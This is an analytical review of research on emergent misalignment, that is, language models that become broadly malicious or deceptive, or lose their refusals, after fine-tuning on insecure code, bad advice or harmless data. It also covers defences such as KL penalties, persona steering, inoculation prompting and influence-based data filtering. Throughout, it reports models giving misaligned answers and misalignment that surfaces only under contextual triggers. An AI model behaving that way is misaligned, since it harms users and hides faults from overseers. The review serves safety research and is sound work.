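Fine-tuning on bad medical advice could in principle produce a model that gives bad medical advice but is otherwise normal. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues obtained this narrow misalignment by penalising KL divergence from the original model, which let them compare the narrow solution with the broad one. According to the summary of this result in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), the broad solution needs a smaller change in the weights and is more stable. After a little further training without the penalty, the narrow models became broadly misaligned.

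A model with two weights illustrates the reasoning. Suppose raising s makes advice worse on every topic, while raising m makes only medical advice worse. Medical advice has a badness of 2s + m, other advice has a badness of 2s, and the model fits the training data best when medical badness is 4. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves s twice as fast as m and stops at s = 1.6 and m = 0.8. The weights have then moved a distance of 1.79, and other advice has a badness of 3.2. With a strong penalty on changes to other advice, s stays at 0 and m has to rise to 4, which is more than twice as far. If slightly worse medical advice would still fit the data better when the penalty ends, s rises twice as fast as m and the misalignment spreads to other topics.

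Some of the difference in distance is unavoidable, because adding a requirement can never shorten the shortest path to a given loss. The size of the difference therefore matters, and it would also help to know whether it is peculiar to misalignment. One could train one model to be terse only on medical questions and another to be terse everywhere, then measure how much greater the distance is for the first. If the extra distance is similar to that found for misalignment, the account explains why fine-tuning generalises, and misalignment is one instance.

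To test whether efficiency causes the spread, researchers would have to make the narrow solution more efficient. In the example, if m had four times as much effect on medical advice, training would stop at s = 0.4 and the badness of other advice would be only 0.8.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, ran something close to this test by varying how many parameters fine-tuning could adjust. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA, the share of misaligned answers fell as the rank increased, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. In a separate comparison, LoRA at rank 32 gave 3.4% and updating all the weights gave 0.3%, a difference that held across four seeds. They suggest that a model with more capacity can build a solution specific to insecure code, so it relies less on a general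 bad character.

Rank also changed the form of the answers. About 80% were prose at rank 1 but only 12% at rank 64, where the model mostly replied in code. But misalignment fell among coherent prose answers too, from 15.8% to 3.1%. More seriously, the pattern didn't generalise. Smaller Qwen models showed no peak at low rank, and updating all the weights on bad medical advice still gave about 22% misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt propose that the outcome depends on both capacity and how far the training task is from the general persona. This may be right, but it makes the account harder to refute unless someone measures that distance before training.

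Zhang and colleagues looked for narrow solutions by varying the learning-rate schedule while training on risky financial advice. No run showed clearly better alignment than another at an equal or lower training loss. The largest difference between runs shrank steadily as they added test questions, as it would if it were mostly noise. This fits the view that the narrow solution is hard to reach, but none of the schedules specifically pushed training toward it.

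### Removing and adding directions

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) removed concepts instead of penalising divergence. Their method deletes chosen directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, but not afterwards. According to Drake and Eberstadt, it reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a Mistral model. The directions came from comparing the original model with one that fine-tuning had already misaligned, so the method can prevent the failure only after it has happened once.

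Deleting a direction also deletes anything else it encodes. In Nadaf's similar experiment, the persona directions overlapped considerably with the direction for behaving as an assistant (average cosine similarity 0.565). Nadaf repeated the experiment after removing the overlap, and misalignment was still 0.0%. This rules out the overlap as the reason misalignment was absent, but the collapse in the narrow task could still explain it.

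*Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes preventative steering, which aims to stop a model from acquiring a bad trait by adding the direction for that trait to its activations during training only. Suppose the activation along that direction starts at 0, and the bad data fit best when it is 3. Ordinary training changes the weights until they produce 3. If the researcher adds 3 during training, the weights don't need to change, and the activation returns to 0 when the steering ends. If the researcher instead subtracts 2, training changes the weights until they produce 5.

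Drake and Eberstadt found that steering away from the misalignment persona while training on bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 24% to about 50% across three seeds. Steering along random directions left it at or below the ordinary level. Steering toward the persona lowers misalignment, and the two opposite effects together are better evidence that the persona matters during training than the reduction alone would be.

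Steering can also change something other than its target. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination (inventing facts) while steering with the hallucination direction. As the steering strength rose from 0 to 3, the attack success rate on one standard test fell from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B. Yet these two models' hallucination scores were still 77.3% and 94.6%, respectively. General knowledge and coherence barely changed.

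Refusals returned while the models went on hallucinating, so the steering must have restored them largely by some means other than stopping the hallucination. Someone who had measured only refusals might have missed this and concluded that learning to hallucinate makes a model unsafe. The apparent size of the benefit also depended on the test. On a different set of unsafe requests, Qwen2.5-7B's compliance levelled off at 25–30%.

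### From a working fix to a cause

It is tempting to infer that if preventing X prevents the failure, X was the cause. Kaczér and colleagues' comparison of defences shows why this is unsafe. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful medical advice with several changes to training:

| Change to training | Misaligned answers in general | Bad medical advice | Incoherent answers in general |
|---|---|---|---|
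| None | 19.8% | 51.7% | 11.2% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% | 0.5% |
| Steering towards an "evil" direction | 0.2% | 29.7% | 1.9% |
| Penalty on changes in activations | 20.2% | 51.3% | 11.1% |
| Adding 5% selected safe examples | 1.5% | 52.4% | 10.6% |

Three very different changes nearly eliminated the general misalignment, so divergence, the evil direction and a shortage of safe examples can't each be the whole cause. They might be steps in a single causal process, or the safe examples might counteract the underlying process without removing it. A change can also prevent misalignment by preventing all learning, as a learning rate of zero would.

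The third column of the table shows that the KL penalty and the steering both reduced how much bad medical advice the model learned, so some of their benefit may come from weaker learning. Both did more harm on other tasks. With the KL penalty, the model couldn't learn arithmetic in which the operators had swapped meanings; it scored 0–1%, compared with 30–38% after ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to teach a smaller model school mathematics, its accuracy fell from 66.3% to 38.3% under strong steering.

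Comparing methods at equal task performance removes much of this ambiguity. Ustaomeroglu and Qu varied the strength of each method and compared the reduction in misalignment with the loss in task performance. In one method, they penalised features they had found using financial advice alone. Averaged over six subjects, this cut misalignment by 93%, while performance on the bad-advice task fell by about 4%. A KL penalty and preventative steering both reduced misalignment less at comparable task performance. Misalignment therefore depends on these features more than on divergence in general.

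In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied a failure in which a model becomes misaligned after training on number sequences written by a misaligned model. Penalising drift towards the misaligned trait during training lowered the rate of malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. They measured drift as a weighted sum of the log probabilities of fixed answers, which describes the model's output but doesn't show what changed inside the model.

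A second useful control is an equally strong constraint somewhere else, but "equally strong" is hard to define. Nadaf's random control removed the same number of dimensions as the persona directions, but a random direction in a 5,120-dimensional space accounts for, on average, only 1/5,120 of an activation's squared length. The persona directions may account for much more, so removing them may disturb the model more. In a neater control, Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept the same features but shuffled which ones the penalty stopped from rising and which it stopped from falling, and the protection weakened. The activation penalty in the table above is a poor control because it changed almost nothing, including task performance.

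Testing an intervention at several doses helps show that its effect isn't an accident of one setting. When Nadaf added the persona directions to the untouched model in increasing amounts, misalignment rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. But side effects usually grow with the dose too, so a smooth curve doesn't show that the intervention is free of them.

Researchers should also try to induce the failure, and to test a claim about training they have to do so through training. Nadaf's injection changes a model while it runs, so it shows that the directions are enough to produce misalignment in a finished model. Chen and colleagues' experiment is closer to the test required, because promoting specialised attention made grammatical ability appear earlier in training. To run the equivalent test for large gradients on the first tokens, researchers would enlarge those gradients on harmless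 data, keep what the model learns the same, and see whether it loses its refusals.

### How many runs does a comparison need?

Most studies report thousands of answers from very few models. For a claim about a training method, the sample size is the number of training runs, because the same random seed affects all the answers from one model. Suppose, for illustration, that the misalignment rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the average rate is 20%, judging 1,000 independent answers from one model adds sampling error of about 1.3 points, which brings the total standard deviation to 8.1 points. Judging 10,000 answers only lowers the total to 8.0.

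The number of runs needed in each arm of an experiment is roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread between seeds)² / (difference to detect)²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the usual 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). With a spread of 8 points, detecting a 10-point difference takes 11 runs per arm, and detecting a 5-point difference takes 41. Researchers need about one more run per arm because they have to estimate the spread from the same runs.

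With three runs per arm, a common number in this literature, the formula gives a detectable difference of about 18 points, and the true figure is higher because the sample is so small. Three runs are enough to detect a fall from 27.7% to 0.0%, but not to establish that two methods a few points apart really differ. The spread also varies widely between set-ups. In Kaczér and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the standard deviation of accuracy across three seeds was 0.5 points with a mild KL penalty and 10.5 points with strong steering. At a spread of 4 points, the formula gives a requirement of only 3 runs per arm to detect a 10-point difference.

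Many comparisons use only one training run per condition. Kaczér and colleagues' table above is an example, so the small differences between its best methods are weak evidence that one is better than another. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight models and thirteen datasets, with one seed for each of the 104 combinations, and acknowledges that its uncertainty estimates don't capture the full variation between runs. Intervals calculated by resampling test questions, such as Nadaf's, have the same limitation.

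A dose series can make single runs more informative, because every run helps to estimate the trend. Tang and colleagues trained one model at each of 13 strengths. If the standard deviation between repeated runs is 8 points, a straight line fitted to 13 runs could reliably detect a total change of about 20 points, so their falls of 39 to 85 points are convincing. They also report that Llama's attack success rate fell to 14.5% and then rose to 22.0%. Under the same assumption, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 11.3 points, so this 7.5-point rise could easily be chance.

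Using the same seed in both arms can save runs if it makes their results similar. If the correlation between paired results is 0.5, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 6 pairs instead of 11 runs per arm. But the altered training may soon make the two runs diverge, and then pairing helps very little.

### How much of the effect passes through the quantity?

Retraining can show that some change in training affects misbehaviour. Mediation analysis separates the part of that effect that passes through a proposed mediator from the rest. For example, the treatment could be fine-tuning on bad advice, with the strength of the misalignment features as the mediator and the misalignment rate as the outcome.

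- The total effect is the difference in misalignment between fine-tuning and not fine-tuning.
- The direct effect is the difference that remains when the features stay at the level they would have had without fine-tuning.
- The indirect effect is the change in the fine-tuned model's misalignment when the features move from that level to the one fine-tuning normally produces.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment gives a rough example. The original model's misalignment rate was 0%. Fine-tuning with the later layers frozen raised it to 38%, but only to 3% when a strong penalty on the features was added. The total effect of fine-tuning was therefore 38 percentage points. If the penalty held the features at their original level and changed nothing else, the direct effect was 3 points and the indirect effect, through the features, was 35.

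The division can depend on how we measure the indirect effect. We could also measure it by raising the features in a model that never saw the bad advice. If the features matter more when other parts of the model have also changed, this gives a number smaller than 35. Both numbers are correct, but they measure the effect of the features under different conditions.

Researchers often estimate these effects from measurements alone, without holding the mediator fixed. This requires that nothing else influences both the mediator and the outcome. Assigning datasets at random doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't randomize the features. A model that learns its data more thoroughly may have both stronger features and more misalignment, even if the features don't cause the misalignment. Researchers usually adjust for a confounder like this, but here the data also affect how much the model learns.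 Adjusting for learning would therefore remove part of the data's effect, while not adjusting would leave the confounding in place. Learning caused the same problem in the earlier example with data D, gradient norm G and misbehaviour B.

Holding the mediator fixed experimentally avoids the problem only if the intervention doesn't also change other things that affect the outcome. Nadaf's removal of the persona directions would give an indirect effect of 27.7 points, which is all of the misalignment, but performance on the narrow task also collapsed, so some of that effect may be due to the model learning less.

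Training adds a further difficulty because the mediating feature's strength at step 100 affects the gradients at step 101, and through them every later value of that feature and of others. Suppressing the feature for a whole run therefore gives other features time to replace it. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment returned under the same penalty, so the direct effect had grown. The estimate of 35 points out of 38 applies to one pass through the data, and a developer who trains for several passes would need to measure it again.

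## What do experiments with altered training data show?

Researchers can change a model's training data instead of its training process. Data are easier to change cleanly than gradients, because a researcher can replace one sentence in every example and leave the rest of the run unchanged. The hard part is working out which property of the data changed the result.

### Three versions of the same code

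Betley and colleagues compared models trained on three datasets. In the insecure dataset, a user asks for help with a programming task, and the assistant writes code with a security hole without mentioning it. The secure dataset has the same requests answered with secure code. The educational dataset keeps the insecure answers, but the user asks for flawed code and gives a legitimate reason. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that GPT-4o trained on the insecure dataset gave misaligned answers to innocent questions 20% of the time, while models trained on the other two showed no broad misalignment.

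The secure dataset rules out the explanation that any fine-tuning on coding tasks breaks alignment. Both datasets contain the same requests, so the requests alone can't be the cause. The comparison doesn't show which difference between the answers matters, since secure and insecure code may also differ in length or style. The effect has not appeared in every model tested. In the GPT-4o replication in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), insecure code raised misalignment by 13.4 percentage points on an alignment benchmark and by 23.1 on a test of deception, but the paper cites earlier work that found no misalignment in Qwen3-32B.

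The educational dataset has the same answers, token for token, as the insecure dataset, so nothing in the answers alone, such as security holes, length or style, can be enough to produce misalignment in ordinary conversation. The educational models didn't simply learn less, either. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that these models write insecure code about as often as models trained on the insecure dataset, so this comparison comes close to the standard of equal task performance.

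The comparison still has the same ambiguity as Giordani's gradient measurements, because the educational request includes both an explicit mention of the flaws and an innocent motive.

### Misalignment that appears only in context

Dubiński and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4.1, training seven models on the educational dataset and seven on the secure one. Both groups almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers wrapped the same questions in text about preparing material for a class, the educational models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while the secure models stayed near zero. Training on the insecure answers had therefore caused some broad misalignment in GPT-4.1, but it appeared only in a context that resembled the training data. The corresponding rate for GPT-4o was 0.3%.

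They also tested whether it matters who wrote the code. Claude had written the original answers, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write its own insecure code for the same tasks and trained GPT-4.1 on each version. These are the misalignment rates on questions with the classroom text:

| Author of the insecure code | Ordinary request in training | Educational request in training |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 64.1% | 8.0% |
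| GPT-4.1 | 44.5% | 0% |

All the code had real vulnerabilities, so the presence of flaws and the reason for them can't explain the whole pattern. A model assigns higher probability to its own code, which should make the losses and gradients smaller. But the flaws in GPT-4.1's code may also have been milder than those in Claude's.

When the researchers elicited GPT-4.1's code in a slightly different way, the educational results were almost the same, at 7.3% and 0.05%, but the gap for ordinary requests narrowed, with rates of 43.9% and 29.0%. The exact rates warrant some caution, because Claude's insecure code produced 57.7% misalignment in one experiment and 35.8% in the other on questions without the classroom text. The two experiments differed mainly in how many tasks passed the filters, about 4,500 in one and 5,900 in the other.

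Diluting bad data can have a similar effect to the educational request. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation was misaligned less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary questions, but 25.0% of the time when instructed to format the answer as a Python string. The harmless conversations had mostly changed where the misalignment appeared, but someone who tested only ordinary questions would conclude that they had prevented it.

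### Changing only the instruction

In inoculation prompting, researchers add an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then test the model without that instruction. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics answers in capitalised Spanish, with the instruction "You always respond in Spanish." When tested without the instruction, the model answered in capitalised English 35% or 75% of the time, depending on the test prompt, although it had seen no such answers in training. When the training instruction was about capital letters instead, the model answered in ordinary Spanish at least 96% of the time.

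To prevent emergent misalignment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." When tested without the instruction, the model still wrote highly insecure code on tasks like those in training, but it was rarely misaligned on other tasks.

Calling the assistant evil also prevents most of the misalignment, even though it gives no innocent reason for the bad code. This suggests that the requests in the educational control don't work only because they give an innocent reason. Both changes give the model some reason to expect bad code.

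An extra instruction might also work just by being present in training and absent in testing, so Tan and colleagues tried several. One stating that the assistant's code often has a subtle error prevented misalignment, but a placebo with similar wording and no mention of errors did not.

Another of their experiments varied what the model already associated with an instruction. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it further on German answers. If those answers came with a general instruction to be helpful, the model began to answer in German as Bob too. If they came with "You are Alice", it kept answering in Spanish as Bob. Without the earlier training, the model began to answer in German as Bob even when the German answers came with "You are Alice".

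The wording alone therefore can't explain the effect. But omitting the lessons also removed Bob's habit of speaking Spanish, so a better control would teach Bob Spanish and Alice a third language. A related experiment with capital letters gave a weaker result, so learned associations don't always work as well as direct instructions.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that inoculation worked in four settings with little loss of the abilities they wanted the model to learn. Instructions that elicited the bad behaviour more strongly before training also prevented it more effectively, as one would expect if the model's prior expectations matter.

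Tan and colleagues propose that inoculation makes the data less surprising and so reduces the "optimization pressure" on the model to change everywhere. Their evidence for this training-dynamics explanation comes from the probabilities of test answers. For example, they asked for the common word for H2O and tracked the probabilities of "WATER" and "Agua" during training. These probabilities show which habit was spreading, but not how strong the gradients were. Testing the explanation would require measuring the gradients with and without the instruction.

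Inoculation can also leave misalignment that depends on context. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with the "evil" instruction. Harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" then triggered misalignment in these models, but not in the original model or in models trained on secure code.

### Predicting the effect of one example

Comparing whole datasets doesn't show which examples do the damage. Retraining without each example in turn would take 5,900 runs for a dataset of 5,900. Influence scores are an attempt to predict the results of such runs from a single trained model:

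influence of example m = −(gradient of behaviour)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of loss on m)

The behaviour is a number that depends smoothly on the weights, such as the log probability of a set of malicious answers. Its gradient shows how that number would change if each weight changed. The last term is the loss gradient for the example. The matrix H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average training loss. The superscript T means multiplying the matching entries of the vectors and adding the results.

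Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, derive the formula by assuming that training has reached the lowest possible loss, where the gradients from all the examples cancel. If example m is given a little extra weight, ε, the model's weights move by −ε × H⁻¹ × (gradient of loss on m) before the gradients cancel again. Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the behaviour gives the change in behaviour, and dividing that change by ε gives the influence.

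A model with one weight shows why this is only a prediction. Suppose the training examples are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each is half the squared distance between the weight and the number. Training brings the weight to the average, 4. H is 1, and the loss gradient on the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. If the behaviour is the weight itself, the influence of the 10 is 6. Removing one of four examples corresponds to an ε of −1/4, so the formula predicts that the weight will fall by 1.5. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives a weight of 2, so the actual fall is 2.

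The prediction is wrong because the formula assumes a tiny change, and removing a quarter of the data is a large one. The formula also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reaches it. Neither is true of a language model after one pass through its data. The full Hessian is too large to compute, so researchers approximate it, often with a method called EK-FAC.

A method that takes less compute is to drop the Hessian and calculate the cosine similarity between the example's gradient and a gradient that would make misaligned answers more likely. This score doesn't depend on the gradients' lengths.

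### Removing a fifth of the bad advice

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested such scores by retraining. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 questions ten times each, and another model scored the answers for alignment.

To find the gradient for misalignment, they weighted each answer's gradient by how far its score was from the average for the same question. If three answers score 2, 4 and 9, their average is 5 and the weights are −3, −1 and 4. This mostly cancels what the answers share, such as being in English. The researchers then removed a fifth of the training data in different ways, with 12 runs for each, combining four random initialisations with three orders of the data:

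| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random examples | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

The effect depended on which fifth of the bad advice was removed, so the examples were not all equally corrupting. Misalignment rose to almost 55% even though the model was trained on less bad advice. How corrupting the examples are on average seems to matter more than how many there are. In line with this, training on a random 5% of the data produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it.

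Twelve runs is a lot for this literature. By the earlier formula, it is enough to reliably detect a 5-point fall if the spread between runs is below about 4.4 points, and a 10-point rise if the spread is below about 8.7. The same pattern appeared in bad advice about cars and education, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Filtering also shortens training, from about 369 steps to 295. The shorter training can't explain the differences between the filtered models, because they all trained for the same number of steps. When Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining examples to restore the original number of steps, the results barely changed.

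Scores calculated from half of the test questions worked as well as scores from all of them, and scores from one type of question, such as those about the model's worldview, also predicted misalignment on other types. These results weaken another possible objection, that the scores were calculated from the test questions themselves.

The scores were informative across their whole range. The researchers sorted the data by influence and trained on each tenth separately. The most influential tenth produced misalignment about 20 points higher than random data did, and the least influential tenth produced misalignment about 20 points lower. The tenths in between mostly fell in order. In another test, they trained on only 1% of the data, or 59 examples, repeated enough times to match the original number of steps. The most influential 1% recovered most of the misalignment, while the least influential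 1% caused very little.

### Is influence just harmfulness?

WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers, labelled all the bad advice as harmful, so the researchers ranked the examples by its confidence. This ranking was less useful for choosing what to remove than ranking by influence, estimated with EK-FAC. In an even mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard told the two apart almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest still left slightly less misalignment than removing those that WildGuard ranked highest. Recognising bad advice is evidently not enough to identify which examples contribute most to broader misalignment.

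The examples suggest that how bad an answer is affects its influence to some extent. One of the most influential answers advises someone with a career gap to claim they worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommends a free beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience. A language model rated how wrong and how overconfident the answers were, and these ratings correlated moderately with influence. But selecting data by the ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence did. Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

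The least influential examples may simply teach the task less well. Training on only the least influential fifth lowered misalignment on career questions themselves from about 95% to just under 80%, so some of the fall in broad misalignment may come from weaker learning, as with several of the defences that change training directly. Weaker learning looks unlikely to explain the whole fall, because misalignment on career questions fell by only about a sixth, while training on the least influential tenth produced 20 points less broad misalignment than training on a random tenth. But this compares results from a fifth of the data with results from a tenth, and a small drop in how well the model learns the task may cause a large drop in broad misalignment. A fairer test would train on the least influential fifth until misalignment on career questions returned to 95%, then measure broad misalignment.

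Influence also depends on the model. Across two seeds of one model, the influence rankings correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and some were negative for careers and education. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data using scores from Qwen or Llama models, the effect was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. Models from the same family didn't consistently agree more than models from different families. Because the same example has different effects on different models, an explanation that mentions only the content of the examples is incomplete.

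These results are also weak evidence against explanations based on the size of gradients. The cosine score ignores size, yet it worked almost as well as EK-FAC, which uses it. Ranking examples by loss, which usually rises with gradient norm, predicted little. The evidence is indirect because the researchers measured the gradients at the end of training, and an example with a small gradient by then could have had a very large one at the start.

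### Influence on a concept

Kowal and colleagues' Concept Influence method replaces the gradient of the behaviour with the gradient of an internal activation along a chosen direction, such as one for "evil". The resulting score predicts how much a training example will strengthen that direction, which fits the idea that training causes misalignment by strengthening a persona.

Concept Influence, a method for scoring training examples, was tested mainly on Qwen2.5-7B with four datasets, covering opinions, medical advice, code and school mathematics. Half the examples in each were harmless and half were bad. Retraining without the highest-scoring examples made the models much less "evil" according to a judge, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence scores on every dataset. With insecure code, training on the full mixture gave an evil score near 1 out of 100, while training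 on a small selection of high-scoring examples gave a score about ten times as high.

This second test of influence scores is useful but easier than Paulo and colleagues' main experiment. Because half the dataset is harmless, a method can do well by separating harmless examples from harmful ones, without ranking the harmful ones by how much damage they do.

Kowal and colleagues also derive two faster methods by simplifying the formula. The first replaces the Hessian and the terms that link activations to weights with identity matrices. This leaves roughly the difference between the activation for the training answer and the activation for the model's own answer, measured along the concept direction. The second also drops the activation for the model's own answer. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with the first method and 57 with the second.

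The simplest version of the method sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples among mathematical mistakes, probably because such mistakes don't look evil. It did best on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% that the simplest version rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8.

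Different rankings of the training examples can pass the same retraining test. On three of the four artificial datasets, the correlation between Concept Influence and ordinary influence scores was only 0.37 to 0.45, although filtering by either reduced misalignment. A successful filter therefore shows that the removed examples mattered as a group, but other groups may have mattered too. The evil scores also don't show whether removing the examples kept the "evil" direction weak, as the method assumes. Researchers could check this by measuring that direction in the retrained models.

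### What lies between data and behaviour

The experiments that change a request, add an instruction or remove examples all alter the data and measure the behaviour, which are the first and last steps of the causal chain. Like swapping the datasets in the earlier example with D and G, they can show that the data matter but not whether the effect came through gradients. Researchers calculate influence scores from gradients, but retraining tests only whether the scores identify damaging examples, not whether the gradients caused the damage.

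Dubiński and colleagues came closest to varying a training quantity along with the data. They collected wrong answers to 5,062 trivia questions from five models and ranked the answers to each question by their loss under the model they were about to fine-tune. They then fine-tuned the model on one rank at a time, with three seeds per rank and an instruction that asked for wrong answers. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under that instruction was 0.2% for the answers with the lowest loss, 8.7% at the fourth rank and 7.4% at the fifth. In Qwen3-32B, it also rose, from 2.7% to 15.8% at the fourth rank.

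Higher loss didn't increase misalignment when DeepSeek was trained without the instruction. The misalignment rate was between 17.9% and 24.9% at every rank, with a slight downward trend. Low-loss answers therefore seem to make inoculation work better, rather than being safe in themselves. Loss was also confounded with authorship, because the lowest-loss answers came mostly from the model itself and the highest-loss ones from smaller or less similar models. Ranking several answers by the same author would separate the two.

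To find out how the data affects behaviour, researchers would have to take several measurements in the same runs. At regular checkpoints, they could measure each example's loss, its gradient norm, and how far its gradient points towards misaligned answers. They would also need to measure the strength of the persona features, performance on the narrow task, and misalignment with and without reminders of the training context. They could then check whether a training quantity changed with the data, and whether it changed before the behaviour did.

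Researchers would then need a run that changes the quantity while the data stay the same. Betley and colleagues' datasets suit this well because the insecure and educational versions have identical answers. At each step, a researcher could calculate every answer token's gradient after both requests, then train on the ordinary request, scaling each token's loss so that its gradient has the same length as after the educational request. In the two-token example, a token with a probability of 0.1 after the ordinary request has a gradient length of 1.27. If its probability is 0.5 after the educational request, its gradient length there is 0.71, so its loss on the ordinary request would need a weight of 0.56.

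Training would continue until the model wrote insecure code as often as before. If broad misalignment then fell to the educational model's level, the educational request could plausibly protect the model by changing the relative size of the token gradients. If misalignment stayed high, the request must protect the model mainly in some other way, perhaps by changing the direction of the gradients.

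## How can rival explanations of the same failure be told apart?

Scaling the token gradients would test only one explanation. When researchers disagree about why a failure happened, they need experiments for which their explanations imply different results, because a result that supports one often fits the others too. Several groups have tried to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals, but much of their evidence fits more than one explanation.

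### Three accounts and what they predict

One explanation is that gradients conflict. Two losses conflict if a step that lowers one raises the other, which happens when their gradients have a negative cosine similarity. Suppose the gradient of the task loss is (4, −3) and the gradient of the safety loss, measured on refusals, is (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is −0.6. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step that lowers the task loss moves the weights by (−0.04, 0.03) and raises the safety loss by 0.03. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) looked for harmless examples that do damage because they move the weights in much the same way as harmful ones.

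*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the failure to poor optimisation settings, such as too high a learning rate. Guo and colleagues think that refusal depends on a low-rank pathway through the last layers (one that uses only a few directions in weight space), and that almost any fine-tuning can disrupt it.

| Experiment | Gradient conflict | Poor settings | Output pathway |
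|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh settings, data with no conflict at the start | Refusals survive | Refusals weaken | Refusals weaken |
| Gentle settings, conflicting data, same task performance | Refusals weaken | Refusals survive | Refusals survive only if the last layers change less |
| Harsh settings, conflicting data, last layers frozen | Refusals weaken | Refusals weaken | Refusals survive |

The three accounts are less exclusive than the table suggests, because they concern different links in the causal chain. For example, conflicting data might do damage only at a high learning rate, and might do it by changing the last layers. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other candidates, including shallow alignment and a "safe basin" in weight space that fine-tuning can leave. Refuting two of the three accounts therefore wouldn't confirm the third.

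### Does harmless data conflict with safety?

He et al. scored harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful answers. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-scoring or the 100 lowest-scoring examples, with five seeds each. The lowest-scoring examples gave an attack success rate of 53.1%, compared with 46.6% for the highest-scoring and 13.0% for a random selection, even though the lowest-scoring should have been the safest.

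A second score, which also accounted for the gradients of refusals, put the examples in the expected order, with 66.5% for the highest-scoring and 3.8% for the lowest-scoring. This is good evidence that gradients measured before training can predict damage. But He and colleagues present the second score as a fix for the first one's failure, so its success on the same data is a weaker test than a new prediction would have been. On Dolly, another instruction dataset, even the lowest-scoring examples gave 17.5%, compared with 8.2% for random ones.

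Guo and colleagues also attribute the conflict account to Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, but that paper's score depends on the size of an example's gradient and doesn't compare it with any safety gradient. Fine-tuning on high-scoring Alpaca examples raised Llama-2's harmfulness from 1.18 to 3.47 on a scale of 1 to 5, while random ones left it at 1.13. If anything, this supports a claim about gradient size.

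Conflict during training is almost guaranteed whenever safety is lost. For a small step of plain gradient descent,

change in safety loss ≈ −learning rate × (task gradient · safety gradient)

The safety loss can rise only if the two gradients conflict at some point during training, even if the actual cause is the settings or the last layers. The conflict explanation is distinctive only if conflict measured before training predicts which data will do damage.

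Removing the conflict between fine-tuning updates and safety examples is a good repair, but it is a poor test of rival explanations, because blocking the steps that raise the safety loss should preserve refusals whichever explanation is right. Kim and colleagues tried A-GEM, a method that uses stored safety examples to stop updates from working against them. After fine-tuning on Dolly, the attack success rate was 0.58% with A-GEM and 15.96% without it.

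*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) directly measured the conflict between task and safety gradients. Their average cosine similarity was 0.02 on harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. The near-zero average on harmless data counts against a general conflict between harmless tasks and safety, though an average can hide a few conflicting examples.

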